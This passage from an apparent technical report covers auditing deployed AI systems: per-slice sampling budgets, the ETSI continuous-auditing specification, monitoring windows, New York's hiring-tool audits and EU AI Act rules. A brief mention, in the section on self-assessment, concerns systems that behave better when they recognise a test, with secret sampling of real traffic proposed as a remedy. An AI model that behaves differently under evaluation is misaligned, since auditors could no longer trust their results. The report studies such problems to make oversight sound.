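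Even this budget assumes that no failures occur. A slice with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would show no failures in 300 cases only 22% of the time. After one failure, the operator needs 473 cases in total to keep the bound at 1%, so it should plan for more than 300 cases or decide in advance when to grade extra ones.

Testing many slices also increases the chance of passing a bad one. If all forty slices had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about two of them would still show no failures in 300 test cases. To keep the chance of any such mistake at 5%, the operator would need about 666 failure-free cases per slice, or 26,640 altogether.

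Combining attributes quickly makes the number of slices unmanageable. Two languages, three tasks and four user groups make 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, which need 7,200 cases at 300 each. Splitting these by two app versions doubles both numbers. Some combinations are also very rare. If a quarter of users write in German, a tenth of requests concern health and a twentieth of users are over 75, and these attributes are unrelated, only 12 or 13 conversations in 10,000 involve all three.

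The operator can instead treat each language, task and user group as a separate slice, which makes nine slices. Each case counts towards three slices, so a balanced sample of 1,200 cases includes 300 for every user group, 400 for every task and 600 for every language. But each full combination then has only 50 cases, and finding no failures among them only rules out failure rates above about 6%. The operator should still give a combination its own 300 cases if there is reason to expect trouble, as Anthropic had with Claude Code sessions that had been idle for an hour.

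### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an operator can grade 1,200 answers a month across four slices. It accepts a rate of seriously harmful answers of up to 2% in writing and in factual questions, 1% in health advice and 0.5% for people in crisis. The table shows three ways to divide the 1,200 answers. The percentage after each number of cases is the upper bound on the failure rate if the graders find no failures.

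| Slice | Share of traffic | Proportional | Equal | Harm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 720 (0.4%) | 300 (1.0%) | 150 (2.0%) |
| Factual questions | 30% | 360 (0.8%) | 300 (1.0%) | 150 (2.0%) |
| Health advice | 9% | 108 (2.7%) | 300 (1.0%) | 300 (1.0%) |
| People in crisis | 1% | 12 (22%) | 300 (1.0%) | 600 (0.5%) |

Proportional sampling matches the mix of traffic. It usually gives a precise estimate of the overall failure rate, and here it supports a verdict on 90% of traffic. But even if all 12 sampled answers to people in crisis are harmless, more than a fifth of such conversations could still contain harmful answers. Equal sampling supports a verdict on every slice except the crisis slice, so it covers 99% of traffic. Only the harm-weighted sample can show that all four limits hold.

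The difference between the sampling methods is clearer when coverage is measured by harm. If the operator assigns half of the possible harm to the crisis slice, a quarter to health advice and an eighth to each of the others, proportional sampling covers 25% of the harm, equal sampling 50% and harm-weighted sampling 100%. The weights are a judgement about whose injuries matter and how much, so the operator should finalise and publish them before seeing any results.

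An operator using harm-weighted sampling must weight the results by traffic before stating an overall failure rate. If 12 of the 600 crisis answers are harmful and none of the others are, the failure rate is 1% in the sample but 0.02% across all traffic. The operator must also search at least 60,000 conversations to find 600 crisis conversations, which costs only about $30 at Clio's 2024 prices. A bigger problem than cost is that the model used for the search may detect only distress that people state openly. If the assistant fails people who don't state their distress openly, the sample will leave out the conversations in which it does harm.

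### Borrowing evidence from other slices

*Hierarchical models* help when some slices have too few cases. They treat the slices as related and move each slice's estimate towards the average, with the largest moves for the smallest slices. A simple version is

estimated failure rate = (failures + κμ) / (n + κ),

where n is the number of graded cases in the slice, μ is the average failure rate across slices, and κ is the number of cases that the average counts for. A program can estimate κ from how much the slices differ. If they are all much alike, κ is large.

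Suppose μ is 2% and κ is 100. A slice with 2 failures in 20 cases has a raw rate of 10%, but the model estimates (2 + 2)/120, or 3.3%. A slice with 40 failures in 400 cases has the same raw rate, but the model estimates (40 + 2)/500, or 8.4%, because the larger sample outweighs the average. When slices are similar, these estimates are closer to the truth on average than the raw rates, and the operator wastes less time on slices whose high failure rates are due to chance.

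The method assumes that, before seeing the results, the operator has no reason to expect one slice to be worse than another. Crisis conversations violate this assumption. If the assistant fails in 2 of 12 of them (17%), the pooled estimate is 3.6% because the assistant did well on writing and factual questions. The operator can reduce the problem by pooling only similar slices, such as different kinds of health advice, or by adding information about which slices carry known risks to the statistical model. For slices where a failure could cause serious injury, the operator should require enough cases from the slice itself and use the pooled estimate only to decide where to look next.

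For a slice with no cases (n = 0), the formula still gives an estimate equal to the average, 2%. An operator that counted this estimate as evidence could report full coverage without having tested the slice.

### Unassigned traffic and new uses

Some traffic will not fit any slice. Chatterji and colleagues include "Other" and "Unclear" among their 24 categories, and Clio discards clusters that are too small. The operator should report such traffic as uncovered, along with slices that have too few cases, and should include both in the total without counting them as passed.

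Suppose the slices that met their limits hold 80% of traffic and those that failed hold 4%. Another 9% is in slices with too few cases to judge, and 7% is unassigned. Coverage is 84%, because it counts slices that failed as well as those that passed. If the operator left out the unassigned traffic, it could claim that 86% of traffic had passed instead of 80%. The omission would also hide some of the uncertainty about the overall failure rate. If the covered traffic fails 1% of the time on average, the rate across all traffic could be anywhere from 0.8% to 16.8%, depending on how often the other 16% fails.

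A use that release tests never included needs the same treatment. When Anthropic released a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could operate a computer in October 2024, it assumed it could not foresee every risk. It had Claude pick out conversations in which the model was operating a computer, ran Clio on a large sample of them, and used the results to refine its safeguards. In this report's terms, computer use was a new slice with known traffic but no verdict, because Clio could show what people were doing with it but the operator would still have had to grade the outcomes.

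Unannounced uses are harder to notice. To find them, the operator can examine a random sample of unassigned traffic in each window. For example, if 30 of 200 sampled conversations concern reading medical scans, and unassigned traffic is 7% of the total, this use makes up about 1% of all traffic. The operator should then create a slice, set a limit, and list the use as uncovered in the attestation until it has graded enough cases. If a wrong answer could cause serious injury, the operator can block the use in the meantime or send users to a qualified person.

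The operator should also sample traffic in the established slices to look for new uses. A classifier with a fixed list of categories may file medical scans under "Analyze an Image", where the model may have passed tests that used only holiday photographs and receipts.

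## The ETSI specification: conformity status renewed window by window

Once an operator has graded results for its slices, somebody has to turn them into a dated statement that the system does or does not meet its requirements. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for doing this repeatedly while the system is in service. ETSI is one of three standards organisations that the European Union recognises. ETSI (2026) argued when it announced the specification on 27 January that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining.

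*ARC-2* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate their "continuous compliance" after release. ETSI proposes its procedure as one way to do this, but the Act does not mandate it. ETSI expects that future harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law, will probably require continuous assessment.

### From a legal requirement to a number

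In the first step, *scoping*, the provider collects in a single document every requirement that applies to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If requirements conflict, the law takes precedence over harmonised standards, and harmonised standards over industry practice and internal policy.

The provider then translates each requirement into something software can measure, a step ETSI calls *operationalisation*. ETSI illustrates this with an invented company, ACME, whose assistant summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies for human agents. The assistant might copy a customer's name, email address or phone number into a summary or a log.

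| Step | ACME's entry |
|---|---|
| Source | EU data-protection law and the AI Act |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Risk | A data breach, with legal penalties and a loss of customers' trust |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs, checked weekly and at every deployment |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data, at most 0.5% |
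| Measurement | A language model component looks for names, and a pattern search looks for email addresses and phone numbers |

Although the requirement prohibits personal data in outputs, the metric allows it in one output in 200. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers considered any rate below 0.5% an acceptable risk. Providers must justify such limits by the system's intended use and risk class, but ETSI sets no limits itself, so two providers could follow the procedure correctly and declare conformity with very different leak rates.

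A provider can also include a supplier's results. The kitchen shop rents its model, so its software could query the model provider's latest conformity status and include it in the shop's own assessment. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance". It would work only if model providers published such a status, and Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot even verify which system is answering their requests.

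### The assessment cycle

In each cycle, software collects evidence such as logs and test results, calculates the metrics and compares them with the limits. It then produces a report with a conformity status and links to the evidence. If the system fails a requirement, the provider corrects the fault, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

ETSI uses "trigger" for anything that starts a cycle, including a scheduled date. Proactive triggers are planned, such as a weekly review or a system update. Reactive triggers are events such as data drift, a fall in performance or a security anomaly. The provider sets a frequency for each requirement, and every deployment of a new model also starts a cycle. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a similar proposal for generative systems, adds deadlines. It requires comparing outputs over a rolling 24-hour window and retesting automatically within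 4 hours of a minor signal. More serious signals also require a manual review within 48 hours, and a newly emerged capability requires a full reassessment.

Under ETSI's procedure, the people who rely on the system, such as customers and regulators, approve the measurement plan at the start. They review the reports regularly but approve the plan again only after significant changes to the system or its requirements. If the plan leaves out a slice, the conformity status can be renewed many times before anyone reconsiders the omission.

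### Three paths and the living certificate

ETSI distinguishes the *auditee* (usually the provider) from the *auditing party*, which judges the evidence, and from the entity that attests to the result. Who fills these roles depends on the path.

| Path | Who judges the evidence | Who attests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually the same outside body |
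| Certification | An accredited certification body | The certification body, which issues or revokes a certificate |

A certification body can go further and issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The body's software reads the provider's evidence as it arrives and can automatically renew or revoke the certificate. The provider is liable for supplying intact evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. Traditional audits usually take place every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. A fault that begins just after an audit could therefore go unexamined for most of a year.

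### A leak rate of 0.3%

The ETSI specification includes a sample report for ACME's assistant. For the window from 1 July to 1 August 2025, the leak rate is 0.3%, below the 0.5% limit, and the status is "conformant".

The verdict depends on the number of outputs checked, which the report does not give. The table shows three samples with the same measured rate. The upper bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

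| Leaks found | Outputs checked | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 11 | 3,700 | 0.3% | 0.49% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.41% |

With 10,000 outputs, the evidence supports the verdict, but with only 1,000 the true rate could easily be above the limit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certifying a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the limit. In the paper's example, with a limit of 5% and 400 test cases, a system passes with 11 failures but not with 12, although 12 failures are only 3% of the cases.

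The main text of the specification is stricter than this example. ETSI requires providers to identify known sources of uncertainty and recommends that they quantify the variability, for instance with confidence intervals, or otherwise document it. If a testing tool contains an AI component, the provider must include that component's uncertainty. ACME's scanner uses AI to look for names, but ETSI's sample documents state no uncertainty for that component. If the scanner missed leaks, the measured leak rate would be too low, so people would have to check some of the outputs.

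The metric also combines outputs with log entries. If the scan covers 10,000 log entries with no leaks and 500 outputs with 30 leaks, the combined rate is 0.29%, even though 6% of the outputs contain personal data. The period covered by the 0.3% is also unclear. ACME scans weekly, and its report covers a month but links to only one evidence file, dated 1 August. The figure could be the average for July or the result of the last scan.

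### A Population Stability Index of 0.27

ETSI's other example is a system that fails. Another invented company, ACME Retail Analytics, forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for a large online shop. If customers' behaviour changes, the forecasts may become inaccurate and leave the shop with too much stock or too little. Every day, software compares current data with the data used to train the model, using the *Population Stability Index*:

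PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j),

where q_j is the share of the training data in group j and P_j is the share of the current data in that group. The index is zero if all the shares are the same.

Suppose half of the orders in the training data came from new customers and half from returning ones, and new customers now place 70% of orders. The index is

(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17.

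ACME's limit is 0.20, so this shift would pass. A shift to 75% new customers would give about 0.27 and fail. In ETSI's sample report for 1 to 7 August 2025, the index is 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days in a row. The status is "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales inputs.

Banks widely use the index for models that predict whether borrowers will repay. They may have to wait 12 months to see who defaults, so in the meantime they check whether current customers resemble those in the original data. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that this rule ignores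 the sample size and the number of groups. With ten equal groups and no change in customers, the index would average about 0.2 for 50 orders a day, but about 0.002 for 5,000. If a group that existed in the training data is empty today, the index is infinite.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness, because with a large sample it can flag a very small change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 clients moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The index for the same change is 0.0001, which better reflects how little has changed. They also suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain. For the shift from 50/50 to 70/30, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%.

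Neither measure shows whether the forecasts are worse. For example, if the model's average error is 10% for new customers' orders and 20% for returning customers' orders, the overall error is 15% when the two groups have equal shares. If new customers' share rises to 75%, the error falls to 12.5%, and if it falls to 25%, the error rises to 17.5%. The index is 0.27 in both cases. Forecasts can also become wrong without any change in the index. If a competitor cuts its prices, the same customers may buy less even though the model's inputs look the same as before, which is called concept drift.

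The verdict in ETSI's example is still defensible, because the company is required to detect and address significant drift, and the index measures drift. But the company also lists accuracy among its quality dimensions, and the sample report contains no measure of forecast accuracy. Unlike a bank, a retailer can check its forecasts against actual sales within a week. Since retraining could introduce new faults, the company could use a high index as a trigger to check the forecast error, then decide from that error whether the model needs retraining.

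### How long the window should be

Suppose ACME's support assistant leaks personal data at a rate of 0.3% for the first 24 days of July and 1.0% for the last seven. The average for the month is

(24 × 0.3 + 7 × 1.0) / 31 ≈ 0.46%,

so the assistant passes. The last week alone, at twice the limit, fails. A customer reading the monthly report on 1 August would believe that the assistant was within its limit when it was currently leaking at double the permitted rate.

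The table compares windows of different lengths that move forward one day at a time. ACME checks 200 outputs a day. The leak rate jumps from 0.3% to 1.0% and stays there for 20 days, until engineers repair the fault. The delays are calculated without random variation.

| Window | Days until the average exceeds 0.5% | Days from repair until it passes again | Outputs in the window | Upper bound when the measured rate is about 0.3% |
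|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% even with no leaks |
| 7 days | 3 | 5 | 1,400 | 0.65% |
| 31 days | 9 | 23 | 6,200 | 0.45% |
| 91 days | Never | Not applicable | 18,200 | 0.38% |

The seven-day window reveals the fault quickly but contains too few outputs to show that a healthy assistant meets the limit. The 31-day window contains enough, but its average stays above the limit for more than three weeks after the repair. With the 91-day window, ACME would never notice the fault. It therefore makes sense to use a short window for alarms and a longer one for renewals, and to let an alarm block a renewal.

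Engineers who run web services have a similar problem. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* compares alarm rules by how many of their alerts are real, how many real events they catch, how soon they sound and how long they continue after a repair. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* suggests starting with two alarms, one for a service that uses 2% of its monthly *error budget* (the number of failures its target allows) in an hour and one for 5% in six hours. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* adds a second window one twelfth as long to each alarm, as Google suggests. The alarm sounds only while both windows show the problem, so it stops soon after the service recovers.

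These settings suit sudden breakdowns. Using 2% of a 30-day budget in an hour means failing at 14.4 times the permitted rate, which for ACME would be a leak rate of 7.2%. A rise to 1.0% would not set off that alarm. ACME also checks only 200 outputs a day, so most five-minute windows would contain one output or none. It can use paired windows, but they need to be much longer.

Overlapping windows can also catch failures that separate windows miss. Suppose the leak rate is 0.8% for four days, two at the end of one calendar week and two at the start of the next. Each week averages 0.44% and passes. A seven-day window that moves forward daily will eventually contain all four days, average 0.59% and fail. Overlapping windows reuse the same checked outputs, so they require almost no extra checking, but the operator looks at the data more often and will get more false alarms unless it uses an anytime-valid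 test.

### Three results instead of two

Under the ETSI specification, providers issue a conformity status when the results meet the limits, and revoke or adjust it when they do not. The status can be compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, but there is no status for a sample too small to support a decision. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) identifies the same gap in established security monitoring and argues for a separate "Inconclusive" status, with a declared limit on how long a decision may be delayed.

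An operator can instead use the same three verdicts as with a confidence sequence: *supported* if the upper bound is at or below the limit, *contradicted* if the lower bound is above it, and *insufficient evidence* otherwise. In the last case, the operator must collect more evidence by a set date.

In the July example, with 200 outputs a day, the last week would contain about 14 leaks in 1,400 outputs. The lower bound is about 0.6%, so the result for that week is "contradicted". The whole month would contain about 28 leaks in 6,200 outputs. The upper bound is 0.62%, so the monthly result is "insufficient evidence", although the measured rate is below the limit.

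The operator should apply the rule to each slice. ETSI's examples are not broken down by slice, but a leak rate of 30 in 10,000 could break down as follows. The numbers are invented, and each bound has 95% confidence.

| Slice | Outputs | Leaks | Lower and upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 7,000 | 7 | 0.05% and 0.19% | Supported |
| English draft replies | 2,000 | 4 | 0.07% and 0.46% | Supported |
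| German summaries | 500 | 1 | 0.01% and 0.95% | Insufficient evidence |
| German draft replies | 500 | 18 | 2.3% and 5.3% | Contradicted |
| All outputs | 10,000 | 30 | 0.22% and 0.41% | Supported |

The total is comfortably within the limit, while German draft replies leak at seven times the permitted rate. A larger sample does not help if the operator looks only at the total. deVadoss calculates that if 1% of traffic fails at three times the limit and the rest is well within it, an audit of 400 cases certifies the system 85% of the time, and one of 1,600 cases practically always does. To test the small group as well, an auditor who samples traffic at random would need about 31,200 cases, of which 312 would come from that group.

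The operator also has to decide what happens to a slice with insufficient evidence. If the claim stays in force, a provider can avoid a failing result by checking fewer outputs, but if it lapses at once, users of small slices lose a service that may be good. In the table, German summaries would need about 1,600 checked outputs to pass at their current leak rate, which would take more than three months at 500 a month. The operator can check a larger share of German summaries, or label the claim as unproven for them until there is enough evidence.

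deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only the AI system's failures will always favour withdrawing it, whatever the replacement costs. If an assistant fails on 8% of tasks and human staff fail on 1%, switching to staff prevents seven failures per 100 tasks. The switch is worthwhile only if the extra cost of the staff is lower than the harm from those seven failures.

Frequent renewals are also a problem for living certificates because each decision is another chance to certify a bad system. deVadoss simulated systems that sought certification 24 times, with some versions acceptable and others exactly at the failure limit. With the same 5% error allowance each time, at least one bad version received a certificate in 23% of the simulated histories. Halving the allowance at each round reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. With a third method, which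 restores part of the allowance after each certification, 92% of acceptable versions passed and bad ones received a small share of all certificates, but 34% of histories still included at least one bad certificate. A certification body therefore has to choose between limiting the share of certificates that go to bad systems and preventing any bad system from being certified.

### Self-assessment or an outside audit

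Self-assessment has practical advantages because the provider already has the logs, can check them daily and can fix a fault without waiting for permission. But the provider also chooses the metric, the limit and the sample, and then declares the result. ACME's own engineers, for example, decided that a 0.5% leak rate was acceptable.

Some of these conflicts remain even with an outside auditor. On every path in ETSI's procedure, the provider writes the measurement plan and runs the software that collects the evidence. The auditor verifies or accepts the plan "where applicable". If a certification body's software only reads the provider's results, it can detect a figure above the limit but not a log the provider omitted.

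deVadoss estimates how much the choice of sample can matter. In his simulations, a provider states which kinds of task its system handles, and the auditor draws test cases in those proportions. By overstating the share of easy tasks, the provider can raise its average chance of certification from 2% to 48% without improving the system. All his data are artificial, and the simulated provider cares only about passing. As a remedy against systems that behave better when they recognise a test, he proposes that the auditor secretly choose a random sample of real traffic in advance and grade it afterwards. The grading has to be independent, or the provider could still distort the result.

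Under European law, a stand-alone high-risk system must go through either internal control or assessment by an independent notified body, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that both routes presuppose an assessment at a single point in time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests dividing the work by how fast the thing being checked changes. Outside auditors would examine a company's governance, security and release decisions in depth once or twice a year, while automated monitoring would track model behaviour and configuration continuously. For a requirement like ACME's, the provider could reasonably scan every day and publish its counts, while an outside body approves the limit and regularly checks a sample it draws itself. The case for letting the provider attest alone weakens as the potential harm from a failure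 increases.

### Adoption so far

Before this specification, two EU projects, EU-SEC and MEDINA, built prototypes of continuous certification for cloud services, according to *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026). Software can often check directly whether a cloud service encrypts its storage, but somebody has to judge whether an AI assistant's answer is right. In *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped write TS 104 008, calls it the first specification that allows providers to track regulatory requirements for AI continuously and automatically.

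There is little evidence that organisations have used the method. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes it favourably but cites no organisation that has tried it. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* announces further work on continuous auditing and on templates for technical documentation, but names no pilots. Knogin's *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit* advertises a software module that carries out the procedure and produces machine-readable conformity records. This is the vendor's own description, and it does not show how often the resulting verdicts are right.

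## How long an audit or evaluation stays valid

A conformity status that software renews every month stays recent, but most audits and evaluations are single documents, so somebody has to decide when to stop relying on them. Evidence can expire on a fixed date, after a change in the system or its use, or once it has probably stopped describing the system well. For example, the kitchen shop's release tests might lapse because a year has passed, the provider has replaced the model, or customers now ask about things that the 500 test questions do not cover.

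### New York City's one-year limit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool if more than a year has passed since its last *bias audit* by an independent auditor. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results on their websites. The law covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions and carries decisive weight in the choice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the date the detailed rules took effect. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* is an unofficial copy of those rules.

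The auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio* by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules require separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

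US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. A tool with a current audit has therefore been measured but hasn't necessarily met a standard.

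The auditor may exclude a group from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP (2023) added this option after public comments. The summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

The 2% limit is a share of the data, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of people. In data on 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,800 even if the tool selected 10% of them and 40% of the most selected group. The ratio would be 0.25, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. In data on 400 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of ten, although selecting one more person from it would raise the ratio by 0.25.

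Applicants who do not state their sex or race are a larger problem. The auditor reports how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 168 of 400 women (42%), so the ratio is 0.84. It also selects 80 of 200 applicants whose sex is unknown. If it selected 20 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men in that group, the true rates are 37.6% for women and 52% for men, and the ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

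An audit stays valid for a year from the date of the audit, however old its data are. It normally uses records of real applicants, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits did not say when the data were collected, so an audit from this month could describe applicants from years ago.

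The rules do not require a new audit after a change. If a vendor retrains its model a week after the audit, the employer can rely on that audit for the rest of the year, unless the retrained model counts as a different tool, which the rules do not specify.

### Compliance with a simple rule

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers about five months after the rules took effect. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices telling applicants about the tool from 13 (3%).

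A missing report does not prove a violation, because the employer may use no such tool, may have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or may have decided that the law does not apply. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

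Employers can also see the results of an audit before deciding whether to publish it. Nearly all the ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.8, and *Null Compliance* suggests that this discretion may be one reason. The highest fine for one continuous violation is $547,500 a year, but publishing a sign of discrimination could expose an employer to larger claims under other laws.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers and auditors often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Anyone who had not saved the old audit could no longer tell whether the tool had become more or less fair.

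*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies. The review covered how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

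According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the Comptroller also found that DCWP had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its process for receiving them worked. DCWP had arranged for technical help from another city office but did not use it consistently. It agreed to most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's account from November, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

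Officials can easily enforce a fixed expiry date only once they know that an employer uses a tool, that the law covers the tool, and that the audit is complete. In New York, most of the difficulty came from establishing those facts.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, how long an assessment stays valid depends mainly on monitoring and on changes to the system. Article 72 says the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, but the article sets no interval for the checks.

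A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with its requirements or alters the intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If its assessment documents describe yearly retraining within stated limits, the company can retrain without a new assessment, much as a device maker can under an FDA change control plan. If the company starts selling the software to choose whom to dismiss, it has altered the intended purpose. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

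The provider usually decides whether a change affects compliance, and bears the cost if it does. Only the monitoring duty covers a change in the applicants or the labour market, because such a change is not a modification.

The Act also sets a time limit on certificates from notified bodies, which are officially designated outside assessors. These certificates last at most four years for stand-alone high-risk systems and five for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Hiring tools normally need no certificate because they go through internal control, which ends in the provider's own declaration. The same ranking software would thus need a new audit every year in New York, while in the EU its assessment could remain valid until somebody substantially modified the software.

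National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Monitoring under Article 72 checks compliance with those duties, so in practice it depends on the same dates.

The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Commission sought to replace the template with guidance. Providers have to check the amended Article 72 to see which applies.

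### Which parts have to match

An operator applying a rule based on changes has to specify which differences between the tested system and the running one count. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) sets out four conditions for moving an AI system from testing into service. First, the software package must be the one that engineers tested. Second, everything else that shapes behaviour must also match what was tested, including the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings. Third, the test results must come from that combination, not an earlier one. Fourth, someone authorised to approve the release must have approved this particular system, in the right order relative to the evidence.

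Some settings are supposed to differ, so a program cannot check the second condition by requiring everything to match. The kitchen shop's test version, for example, uses a copy of the order database with invented customers. Azarang therefore divides the parts into two lists, which the operator must fix in advance. Source code, instructions, software libraries, tool interfaces, model names and safety settings must match, and any difference blocks the release. The environment's name and settings meant to vary between environments may differ, and the program only reports those differences.

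The shop would have to decide whether to list its policy pages among the items that must match the evaluated version or among those that may differ. Requiring every page to match would void the evidence whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake, but letting them all differ would allow the shop to cut its return period without anyone checking whether the assistant's answers are still right. The shop could require a match only for pages that state a deadline or a price.

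The comparison also needs a reliable way to identify each part, since a name or version number can stay the same when the part changes. A *digest* is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different digest. In one system that Azarang examined, every digest in the release record was correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

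Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms for building or running software and AI systems, and graded each one twice. By default, none recorded a digest of the full combination, though 16 of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents assigned fixed version numbers. A company that relies on default records therefore can't use digests to prove that the system in service is the one it tested.

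The survey covers what the platforms document, which may differ from what they do, and one overlooked page could overturn a negative result. The problem is smaller for simple systems. A digest of the source code is enough if the model and tools change only when the code does and the system retrieves nothing while it runs.

### Reused test results in 714 pipelines

Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so teams often keep old results for the parts they believe a change did not affect. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how often that belief is wrong.

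The study covered projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides machine-learning work into stages such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. Developers list each stage's inputs, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a listed input has changed. If a developer forgets to list a file, DVC may keep a result that the current code would no longer produce.

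In October 2026 Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected 3,524 candidate projects and kept the 714 that met their criteria, such as having at least two stages and ten usable saved changes. For each of 38,083 saved changes, they worked out which stages DVC would have repeated and compared this with the files that each stage's code actually imports or names. They counted a reused result as outdated if one of those files had changed in a way that could matter.

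DVC's own rule would have avoided 83.4% of the work, but it would have reused at least one outdated result after 3.3% of the changes. Those changes occurred in 218 pipelines (31%).

The table compares this with stricter rules. The last column also counts changes to the files that list required software packages, which might affect any stage.

| Rule | Stages repeated | Changes with an outdated result | Same, including software packages |
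|---|---|---|---|
| Listed inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Listed inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The above and software packages | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Everything, after any unlisted change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Letting a program find the imported code removes most of the outdated results while adding less than two percentage points of work. Random spot checks helped much less. Even if every outdated input had changed the output, repeating 10% of the reused stages and fixing each gap found would have reduced the affected changes by only 22%, because developers keep adding new files.

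Many outdated results would have done no harm. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 cases by hand and found a real unlisted input in 36, but only 14 of the changes would plausibly have altered the output. By that estimate, about 1.2% of all changes left a materially wrong result in use. Evaluation stages had the highest rate of outdated results among those reused, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Outdated evaluations are the most serious case for an attestation because it relies on their results as evidence.

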